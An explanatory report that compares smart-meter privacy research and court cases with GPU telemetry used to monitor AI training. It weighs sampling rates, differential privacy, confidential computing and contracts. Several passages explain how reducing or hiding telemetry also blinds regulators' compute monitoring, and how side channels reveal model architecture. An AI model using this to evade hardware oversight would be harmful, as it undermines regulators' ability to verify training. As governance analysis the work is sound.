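In *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation*, Schirmer, Mporas and Sheikh-Akbari (2020) played one minute of each of 20 videos on two different monitors and measured the monitors' electricity use 50 times a second, 100 times as often as the German meter. One monitor stood for the home's television and the other supplied the reference recordings. They added electrical noise recorded in a British home with up to 26 appliances running. Their best method identified the right video 93.6% of the time in a closed-set test, where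 it only had to choose among the 20 videos.

### What slower readings show

Ordinary smart meters report too slowly to reveal what a household is watching, although people often cite the German experiment as evidence that any smart meter can. Many record a total every 15 minutes, half-hour or hour. A two-hour film would cover only eight 15-minute readings, each of which would also include the electricity used by everything else in the home. Readings every few seconds usually require a special meter or a separate device that the household connects itself.

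Averaging also makes individual appliances harder to identify. A meter recording at 15-minute intervals would show the example home using about 703 watts in the first quarter-hour, then 120, 203 and 287. The first figure suggests that someone was using an appliance, but many combinations of appliances could produce it. An hourly meter would show only the average, 328 watts.

Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that appliances start to become harder to detect once the interval between readings exceeds half the time they stay on. By this rule, an observer would need a reading at least every 90 seconds to reliably detect a kettle that boils for three minutes, and every seven and a half minutes to detect the refrigerator in the example. An electric car that charges for four hours would still be visible in hourly readings.

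Software can detect whether a home is occupied without identifying individual appliances. Power use is usually higher and more variable when people are home, because they cook, wash and turn on lights. The software has to discount refrigerators and other appliances that run whether or not anyone is there. Chen and colleagues report accuracies of 70% to 90% across a range of homes, and illustrate the method with one-minute averages. The lower end of that range may not mean much, because if someone is home 75% of the time, a program that always answers "occupied" is right 75% of the time.

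Infrequent readings collected over many months can also reveal what kind of household lives in a home. *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data* (Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues, 2014) used half-hourly records from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half to try to infer facts such as the number of residents and whether they had jobs. Accuracy was above 70% for many characteristics and above 80% for some. As with occupancy, how good such a score is depends on how common each characteristic is.

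Longer intervals between meter readings therefore protect some facts much better than others. An observer could identify a film from the changes in power use between scenes, but a 15-minute average removes those changes. Household size affects electricity use every day, so an observer with enough half-hourly readings can still estimate it.

### Matching anonymous records to homes

Removing the name and address doesn't always make a meter record anonymous. Jawurek, Johns and Rieck (2011), in *Smart Metering De-Pseudonymization*, studied records from 53 households in which codes replaced the names. An observer who knew when a family had been away could look for a record with unusually low use on those dates. The researchers could also recognise a household by its habits after its code had changed. Both methods still worked on lower-resolution data.

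Homes with solar panels face a further risk because the panels' output reveals the home's location. The panels produce most at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and solar noon comes four minutes later for each degree of longitude to the west. At 40 degrees north, a degree of longitude is about 85 kilometres, so an error of one minute in the estimated time of solar noon shifts the estimated location by about 21 kilometres. The length of the day gives the latitude. An observer can average over many days to reduce the errors caused by clouds, trees and the angle of the roof.

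Chen and colleagues describe tests of two methods for locating solar sites from their power output, using ten sites in different US states. The first method used the sun's timing and readings taken every minute. It often located a site to within a few kilometres, but some errors were much larger. The second compared changes in output with local weather records, and located all ten sites to within a few kilometres using only hourly readings. The hourly data gave better results because weather leaves a distinctive pattern over hours and days.

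A utility's meter usually records the difference between what a home uses and what its solar panels produce. Chen and colleagues had already shown that software can separate the two. The estimated location, combined with satellite images of rooftops, might identify the house. The Department of Energy's voluntary code for US utilities did not require a customer's consent to release records without names and addresses, but such records may not be anonymous for homes with solar panels.

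### The Dutch Senate and the Naperville case

The first major political defeat for smart meters came in the Netherlands. The government had proposed to make them compulsory, with 15-minute electricity readings and hourly gas readings. A household that refused one could have faced a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. In 2008 a Tilburg University study, commissioned by the Dutch consumers' association, concluded that the plan was incompatible with the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the government had not shown that it needed such detailed readings from every home. The Senate refused to approve compulsory meters in April 2009, and parliament passed a revised law in 2011 that made them voluntary.

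The leading U.S. decision is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. It replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could pay to have the meter's radio turned off but could not keep their old meters. A residents' group sued under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government.

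The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin first had to decide whether collecting the readings was a search. It relied on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the camera, which few members of the public used, revealed what was happening inside a home. The appeals court reasoned that 15-minute readings could also reveal this. The new meters gave the utility nearly 3,000 readings a month instead of the single monthly total from an old meter.

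The city argued that residents had chosen to share the data. US courts often hold that people give up their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily share with someone else. The appeals court replied that residents had no real choice, because they could not realistically live without electricity.

But the court also held that the search was reasonable. The utility collected the data to run and modernise the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and city policy required police to get a warrant or court order before seeing it. The ruling covered only the city's existing practice, and the court warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police or other officials to obtain.

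### Rules on interval, purpose, consent and access

Some countries give households more control as readings become more detailed. Under the Dutch law of 2011, a household could refuse a smart meter or have one installed with remote reading turned off. Otherwise, the grid operator could read the meter for basic purposes such as billing every two months, but needed consent for daily or more frequent data. Under similar British rules adopted in 2013, suppliers could collect monthly readings for billing, daily readings unless the customer objected, and half-hourly readings only if the customer agreed. Britain has since made half-hourly readings the norm for calculating what suppliers owe for electricity, though households can opt out.

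California's rules depend more on what the data is used for. A 2010 state law bars electricity companies from disclosing customers' consumption data without consent, except for certain purposes such as running the grid. In 2011, the state's utilities commission added detailed rules for the large private companies. These companies can use the data without consent to supply electricity and send bills, but need permission for unrelated purposes such as marketing. Contractors that handle the data for them must follow the same restrictions.

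Another approach is to keep detailed readings in the home. A meter can calculate the monthly bill and send the total with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct, so the utility never receives the individual readings. Each new type of question needs its own proof. The method protects the household well, but Chen and colleagues point out that the utility loses information that could make the grid more efficient and reliable.

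### The Sacramento litigation

Despite California's law, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility with 650,000 customers, spent more than a decade searching its records for homes that might be growing cannabis and giving the results to police. The programme closely resembled Hart's "routinized discovery". SMUD looked for high monthly use and analysed hourly readings for certain patterns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the residents who sued, says SMUD sent police more than 33,000 tips.

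High electricity use is weak evidence of a crime. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD's threshold for high use fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such use, and one had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours at home the month before. Some also treated customers' ethnicity as suspicious. One recorded "4k, Asian" as the reason for suspecting a home, with "4k" meaning 4,000 kilowatt-hours.

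Police usually requested data for whole zip codes at a time, on a form that SMUD had drafted. The form already stated that the request was part of an ongoing investigation, one of the exceptions in California law. At the hearing, Judge Shelleyanne Chang called the practice "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code". In November 2025 she ruled that regular requests for everyone's data, without any report of a crime, were not an investigation.

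Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (8 January 2026) ordered SMUD to stop giving the police customers' names, addresses and consumption data by postal district unless there was an ongoing investigation. The order is fairly narrow. The court rejected the claim that SMUD had violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, as well as all claims against the city and its police chief. It also ruled that the Asian American Liberation Network, one of the three petitioners, had no standing to sue, so only the two individual residents won. Their win was based on a statute, which the legislature could amend.

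According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), filed in March, the residents' lawyers worked on the case for more than four years, questioned seven witnesses under oath and reviewed nearly 100,000 pages. They asked SMUD to pay about $2.1 million, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 April. Much of the evidence came from the city and other local governments, because SMUD had not kept many of its communications with police. Few of the customers in those 33,000 tips could have uncovered the programme on their own.

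### Hiding loads with a battery

A household can also change what the meter records. If a battery supplies power whenever an appliance switches on and recharges slowly afterwards, the meter shows a smoother load. Hart suggested in 1989 that a storage device could conceal appliances by charging and discharging at random, but added that the utility could tell that someone was doing this.

The size of the battery depends on what the household wants to hide. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses only 100 watt-hours, so a small battery could hide it if it can deliver 2,000 watts. Hiding a week's absence is much harder, because the household has to produce a convincing load for days when nobody is there.

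Chen and colleagues describe batteries as expensive to install and maintain but give no price. As a rough illustration, if a five-kilowatt-hour battery cost $5,000 to install and lasted ten years, it would cost $500 a year. If it cycled fully every day and lost 10% of the energy, it would waste about 183 kilowatt-hours a year, adding about $27 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Because most of the cost is the battery itself, a household that already owns one for its solar panels would pay much less, although using it to hide appliance use may interfere with storing solar power.

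An electric water heater is a cheaper alternative because it has to heat the water anyway. Chen and colleagues varied when a 50-gallon heater ran, so that the home's electricity use suggested someone was there even when it was empty. They scored an occupancy detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Over one week in one home, the method lowered the detector's score from 0.44 to 0.045. It also hides the real pattern of use from a utility trying to plan for demand, and homes that heat water with gas can't use it.

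### Meters and accelerators compared

The table sets an ordinary household meter beside a data-centre accelerator.

| | Household smart meter | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Total electricity entering the home | Sensors and counters on each chip |
| Sampling interval | Usually 15 minutes to an hour; seconds with special equipment | One minute by default in Fleet Intelligence |
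| Mixed loads | Yes: every appliance adds to one total | Often no: one job may have the whole chip |
| Who is exposed | The people living there | The tenant, and sometimes the operator |
| Legal protection | Constitutional and human-rights protection of the home; data-protection and utility laws | Mainly contracts and trade-secret law |
| Right to refuse | Varies: the Dutch law of 2011 gave one, and Naperville did not | A tenant can decline to enrol its own machines, but may have no say if the operator enrols them |

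By default, Fleet Intelligence takes readings 15 times as often as Naperville's meters, and takes dozens of them from each chip. An observer also has fewer overlapping signals to separate, because a chip often runs one job at a time, whereas Hart's method was designed for appliances that share one supply. The building's total power is more like a household meter reading, since it combines every tenant's usage.

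Hart's method would not work very well on a single chip, because a chip's power varies continuously and often has no clear steps. The television experiment is a closer parallel, because Greveler and colleagues compared a power trace with predictions for known films, much as classifiers compare an accelerator's trace with traces from known workloads or models. Both methods work best when the film, workload or model to be identified is already among the known ones.

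The legal comparison is weaker because *Kyllo* and *Naperville* were about what people do inside their homes, where courts give the strongest protection. Companies also have rights against government searches, but the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private chip maker that collects telemetry under a contract. To protect a trade secret, a company generally must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that someone obtained or used it improperly. If the company agreed to share its telemetry, the outcome may depend on what the contract allows the recipient to do with it.

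The harm also differs. Someone who learns a family's routine might use it to burgle or harass them, while someone who learns a company's training schedule may gain a commercial advantage. A family may keep the same routine for years, but the training schedule loses much of its value once the company releases the model.

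## Reducing what telemetry discloses

Researchers disagree about whether usage telemetry needs much protection. Rahman and Tajdari call the nine readings their classifier uses "privacy-preserving" because the readings give no access to a model's weights, training data or code. Researchers who study side channels treat the same kinds of reading as a leak. The two groups mostly agree about what the readings contain but define privacy differently.

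### The dispute over content-agnostic telemetry

Usage telemetry exposes much less about a company than an inspection of its code or data would. Rahman and Tajdari write that companies would object to such an inspection on legal, operational and ethical grounds, and that a regulator can instead use power, temperature and utilization to tell whether a company is training a model. Some governance proposals need even less information. In one that Ansari describes, cloud operators count the chip-hours each customer uses, without looking at the customer's data or code.

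Side-channel researchers compare telemetry against a baseline of disclosing nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a trained model as valuable intellectual property and list power, timing and memory access patterns among the ways it can leak. In one attack they review, the accelerator kept all its data encrypted in memory, and an observer could see only which memory addresses the chip read and wrote, and when. That was enough to narrow the structure of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, to 24 candidates.

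The two positions conflict most directly over hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses, such as the number of layers. Rahman and Tajdari say that their readings give no access to these. But Chaudhuri and colleagues used two of the same nine readings, power and temperature, to work out the number of layers or attention heads in models from a known set, though they sampled them about seven times a second instead of once. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a monitoring system called WAVE as an example of privacy-preserving oversight. But WAVE reads detailed performance counters and can tell families of inference workload apart with 87% to 93% accuracy, and a customer might well want to keep the type of workload private.

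The sensors don't read content, but a recipient can still infer something about it from their readings, as the experiments on architecture show, at least for known models. How much a recipient can infer depends on how often the readings arrive, how detailed they are and what else the recipient knows.

O'Gara and colleagues, who support hardware monitoring, warn that reports on AI chips could threaten trade secrets, and that leaks could speed up competition by showing developers what their rivals have achieved. Even the fear of leaks might push a company to work faster and take less care over safety.

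### Taking fewer readings

Readings taken once a minute hide individual layers and most training steps. Hourly readings would also hide short pauses, such as those for checkpoints. Neither would hide a 60-day training run, and even daily readings would show its start and end to within a day.

Taking readings less often need not make faults much harder to find, because many of the fault readings on NVIDIA's list are running totals, such as memory errors over the chip's life and the time for which overheating has slowed it. An operator that checks these totals once an hour will still learn about a fault, though not exactly when it happened. An hourly temperature reading, however, could miss ten minutes of overheating. Less frequent readings hardly affect billing, because rental times and energy totals don't depend on how often readings are taken.

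Taking readings less often impairs verification most. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter that took one reading a second missed most training runs. Regulators and competitors look for the same patterns, so a sampling rate low enough to hide training from a competitor may also hide it from a regulator. An operator can avoid part of this trade-off by selecting which readings to report according to their purpose. For example, it could report faults every minute and omit the detailed activity of the arithmetic circuits.

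### Totals in place of time series

An operator needs only the number of chip-hours to bill a customer. A daily total hides what time of day users are active and every pause and training step, but it still shows growth from week to week. It is also of little use to an engineer, because a chip that ran at half speed all day can have the same total as one that ran normally until noon and then stopped.

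An operator can also combine many customers' usage into one total. This hides each customer's usage only if nobody can subtract the others'. Suppose an operator publishes a daily total for five customers, and one is known to have left on 1 June. If the total falls that day from 2 million chip-hours to 1.4 million, and the others' usage is steady, the departed customer was using about 600,000 chip-hours a day, equivalent to 25,000 chips running around the clock. If the total covered only two customers, each could work out the other's usage exactly by subtracting its own.

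Secure aggregation lets several operators calculate a joint total without showing each other their own figures. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a total is below a legal limit without revealing the total. But once someone publishes an exact total, neither method stops others from subtracting the figures they already know to work out the rest.

### Adding noise: differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses the subtraction problem by adding random noise to each published figure. The noise has to be large enough that the figure would look much the same with or without any one job. Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if

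Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here *D* and *D*′ are any two sets of records that differ by one job, and *S* is any set of possible published results. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, the published figure can change the odds that a job took place by a factor of at most *e*, about 2.7. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the job took place could end up at most about 73% sure that it did.

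The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to meet this definition. It draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The operator sets its scale, *b*, with the formula

*b* = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one job could change the true figure. The scale equals the average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, and the noise exceeds three times the scale about 5% of the time.

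Suppose an operator wants to hide whether a 1,000-chip job ran on a given day. The job could change the day's total by 1,000 × 24 = 24,000 chip-hours, so at ε = 1 the noise scale is also 24,000 chip-hours. The larger the day's total, the smaller this noise is relative to it.

| Total to publish | True daily total, with every chip in use | Noise scale | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
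| A fleet of 100,000 chips | 2,400,000 chip-hours | 24,000 | 1% |
| One customer with 2,000 chips | 48,000 chip-hours | 24,000 | 50% |

The fleet's total is still accurate enough to track demand, but the customer's total is too inaccurate for billing. At $2 per chip-hour, the average error on a $96,000 bill would be $48,000. A regulator also couldn't use the customer's total to check whether that customer has exceeded a limit.

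Publishing more figures weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the 1,000-chip job runs for 60 days, it affects 60 daily totals. To keep the overall ε at 1, the operator would have to use an ε of 1/60 for each daily total, and the noise scale would rise to 1.44 million chip-hours, or 60% of the fleet's daily total. A single total for the whole period is much less noisy relative to its size. Its noise scale is also 1.44 million chip-hours, but the true total is 144 million, so the noise is again only 1%.

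Large jobs get less protection from the same noise. The 8,192-chip training run from earlier would add about 197,000 chip-hours to a day's total, more than eight times the noise scale. Someone who saw the published total could revise their odds that the run took place by a factor of up to about 3,600. To protect the run as well as the smaller job, the operator would need noise of about 8% of the fleet's total. Differential privacy used in this way protects customers only from people who see the published figures, since the operator still has the exact ones.

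### Computing the answer on the machine

Nine readings a second add up to 777,600 per GPU each day. If the machine ran the classifier itself, it could send a single result instead, such as whether the GPU had trained a model that day, and the recipient would have no readings to reuse for other purposes.

But the answers can be sensitive too, since a daily yes or no would reveal when training began and ended. Answering a narrower question discloses less. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for operators to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. In the 60-day example, an alert at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would go out on the 36th day. The regulator would learn that the run was large and when it crossed the threshold, but not how many chips it used or when it began.

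The recipient has to trust an answer that it can't check against the readings. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for monitoring an operator that might cheat: the chip must protect its readings from tampering, the messages must carry a signature based on a key in the hardware, and the recipient must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Cryptographic proof of training is another possible safeguard, but Ansari counts it among the least mature mechanisms.

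Mistakes are also harder to correct. If the software wrongly flags a customer for training a model, the customer needs evidence to dispute the result, so the machine should keep the original readings for a while. The approach also doesn't suit fault-finding, because engineers often don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves, which would reduce the need to send data to a regulator. But whoever sets the rules would then control what the chips can do. To limit that power, the researchers suggest any update might need the approval of several countries. They cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a back door that let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority. It was never widely used because of concerns about privacy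 and weaknesses in the technology.

### Restricting who can read

After researchers published *Rendered Insecure* in 2018, NVIDIA changed its drivers to block regular users from the detailed GPU performance counters, according to its *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. An administrator can restore access for everyone, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. The drawback of the restriction is that developers need the counters to find out why a program is slow.

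Chaudhuri and colleagues propose similar restrictions on power and temperature sensors. Ordinary users would see only key figures, such as utilization and memory use, and a warning if the chip ran too hot. That would stop one tenant from repeating the experiment on another. But if the remaining figures described the whole chip, they could still reveal something about another tenant's model, since variations in GPU utilization helped to tell architectures apart in the MIT Supercloud study.

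Operators would still have access to the telemetry, so they also need to limit what they pass on. One common tool, DCGM Exporter, lets them choose which readings to collect. Elastic's *Nvidia GPU Monitoring* notes that the exporter can also label each reading with the container and namespace it came from, which are units for organising programs on a cluster. These labels help an operator tell which team used what, but they may also contain a project's name. An operator could keep the labels in its own billing system and remove them before sending readings elsewhere.

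Chip designers can also make the physical signals less informative. Mohammadi and colleagues describe masking, which combines sensitive values with random numbers so that power draw no longer depends on those values. Another method, balanced logic, switches the same number of bits in every operation. Both methods slow the chip, and masking also uses more power, while balanced logic takes up more space. They mainly protect weights and inputs, which usage telemetry barely reveals, and neither would hide the start of a training run.

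### Separating tenants

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores and memory. The parts still share power and temperature sensors, so Chaudhuri and colleagues consider MIG inadequate against their method. Giving each tenant a whole chip leaves no other tenant on it to read those sensors, but this is expensive for small jobs. At $2 an hour per chip, a tenant that needs one-seventh of a chip would pay $48 a day instead of about $7.

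Giving each customer a separate chip can make the readings more revealing to the operator, because all of the chip's activity comes from one customer. But it may also give the operator fewer readings. With pass-through, a tenant's virtual machine (a software-defined computer running on the operator's hardware) controls the entire GPU. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's virtual GPU software can manage such a GPU only from inside the tenant's virtual machine. The operator would need another source of readings, such as the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to maintain the server remotely.

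### What confidential computing turns off

When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that customers should disable telemetry in more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and MIG. It added that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. NVIDIA's documentation only partly reflects the advice to disable telemetry.

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it. The CPU isolates and encrypts the tenant's virtual machine so that the operator can't read its memory. The GPU and the tenant's software first set up shared encryption keys, and the GPU then provides a digital signature showing that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The tenant's programs can run on the GPU only after these steps. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how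 this works on two generations of NVIDIA chips. The table combines that description with NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide (NVIDIA, 2025).

| Source of information | What confidential mode does | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed performance counters | Disables them | A separate development mode turns them back on |
| Management controller | Cuts its access to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail" | The operator can see whether the card is healthy |
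| NVIDIA's driver on the operator's system | Normally requires the operator not to install it, and hides the GPU | The tenant runs the driver in its own virtual machine |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypts the data | The amount and timing of traffic may still be visible |
| Links between GPUs | Encrypts the data on Blackwell chips, but not on the older Hopper chips | As above |

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA disables the counters because an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing, so the company accepts the side-channel researchers' argument about them. But in discussing side channels, they don't say that the mode also turns off the power and temperature readings inside the tenant's virtual machine, which Chaudhuri and colleagues used. Leaving those readings on would matter less in this mode because it gives the whole GPU to one tenant, who would see only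 its own usage.

The bigger gap is that confidential mode doesn't support MIG, so tenants who share a chip through MIG can't use it for protection. An operator that wants to follow NVIDIA's advice would have to block the sensors some other way.

An operator can still learn a lot about a confidential job. It knows how many chips the customer rents, and it can measure power where electricity enters the server or rack. Its network switches also record the size and timing of transfers between machines, even when the contents are encrypted, and LLMPrism reconstructed training jobs from those records alone.

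The mode could also interfere with Fleet Intelligence, whose agent gets most of its readings through NVIDIA's software on the machine that controls the GPU. On a confidential system, that machine is the tenant's virtual machine. A neocloud would probably need the tenant's cooperation to provide detailed readings, but it could provide an inventory from its own records. A regulator that relied on operators for GPU readings would have the same problem. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the protected environment could itself produce trustworthy counts of a chip's operations.

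Confidential computing seems to slow inference only slightly. NVIDIA measured minimal overhead when its Blackwell Ultra chips served a large Qwen language model under steady load. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the switch to confidential computing as seamless for users.

Large training runs are likely to slow down more. The mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data straight to and from GPU memory, and a confidential virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs. The 8,192-chip run would therefore need 1,024 virtual machines, which would exchange results over slower paths. The mode also blocks profiling tools and makes some timing measurements inaccurate, so developers may have to find performance problems before they turn it on.

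### Contracts and law

A chip maker that diagnoses faults for its customers may need detailed readings. Contracts then have to limit what it does with them.

A contract can start by limiting what the supplier may use telemetry for. NVIDIA already publishes a reason for collecting each reading, and a customer could ask to make those reasons binding. Some are narrow, such as using memory errors to decide which chips to retire, but others are so broad that they would restrict very little. For example, NVIDIA's reasons for collecting GPU utilization include capacity planning, and a supplier might argue that this covers deciding which customer's order to fill first.

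Deleting readings sooner reduces the damage from a leak or a later change of policy. If Fleet Intelligence kept readings for 30 days instead of the default 365, its records would never cover a whole 60-day run in detail. Anyone watching during the run could still note the important dates. Billing and warranty claims need a longer history, but monthly totals and fault counts would usually be enough.

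A ban on competitive use would forbid the recipient from using a customer's readings to design rival products, set prices or help another company it has invested in. It should also keep the readings away from staff who do that work. Breaches are hard to detect, so the customer would want a log of who opened its records and the right to have an auditor check that log.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend that disclosure ideally happen only with the knowledge and consent of the hardware's owner or operator. When chips are rented, the readings reveal information about the tenant's work, but the tenant is often neither the owner nor the operator. A cloud contract could require the operator to tell tenants which readings it sends to whom, and to get their agreement before adding more.

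The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, prohibits companies from using data they hold from connected products to work out a user's economic situation or production methods in ways that could undermine the user's commercial position. But the Act doesn't cover products whose main function is to process data for someone other than their user, so it may not protect customers who rent chips.

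Data sent to a regulator needs protection from publication. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company sending telemetry to an agency would therefore be wise to get that assurance in writing. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The EU's AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets they obtain while enforcing it.

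These laws mainly prevent disclosure to outsiders and may not stop an agency from using the data for a new purpose of its own. Despite California's limits on electricity records, the Sacramento utility gave those records to police for years. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for rules on which officials may see what information and when, with court review, whistleblower protections and a reassessment of the rules at least once a year. They would also limit monitoring to the most powerful AI hardware.

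Even an agency that follows every rule can attract hackers if it holds sensitive data about many companies. It can reduce that risk by not collecting data it doesn't need. For an export audit, the signed inventory report may be enough.
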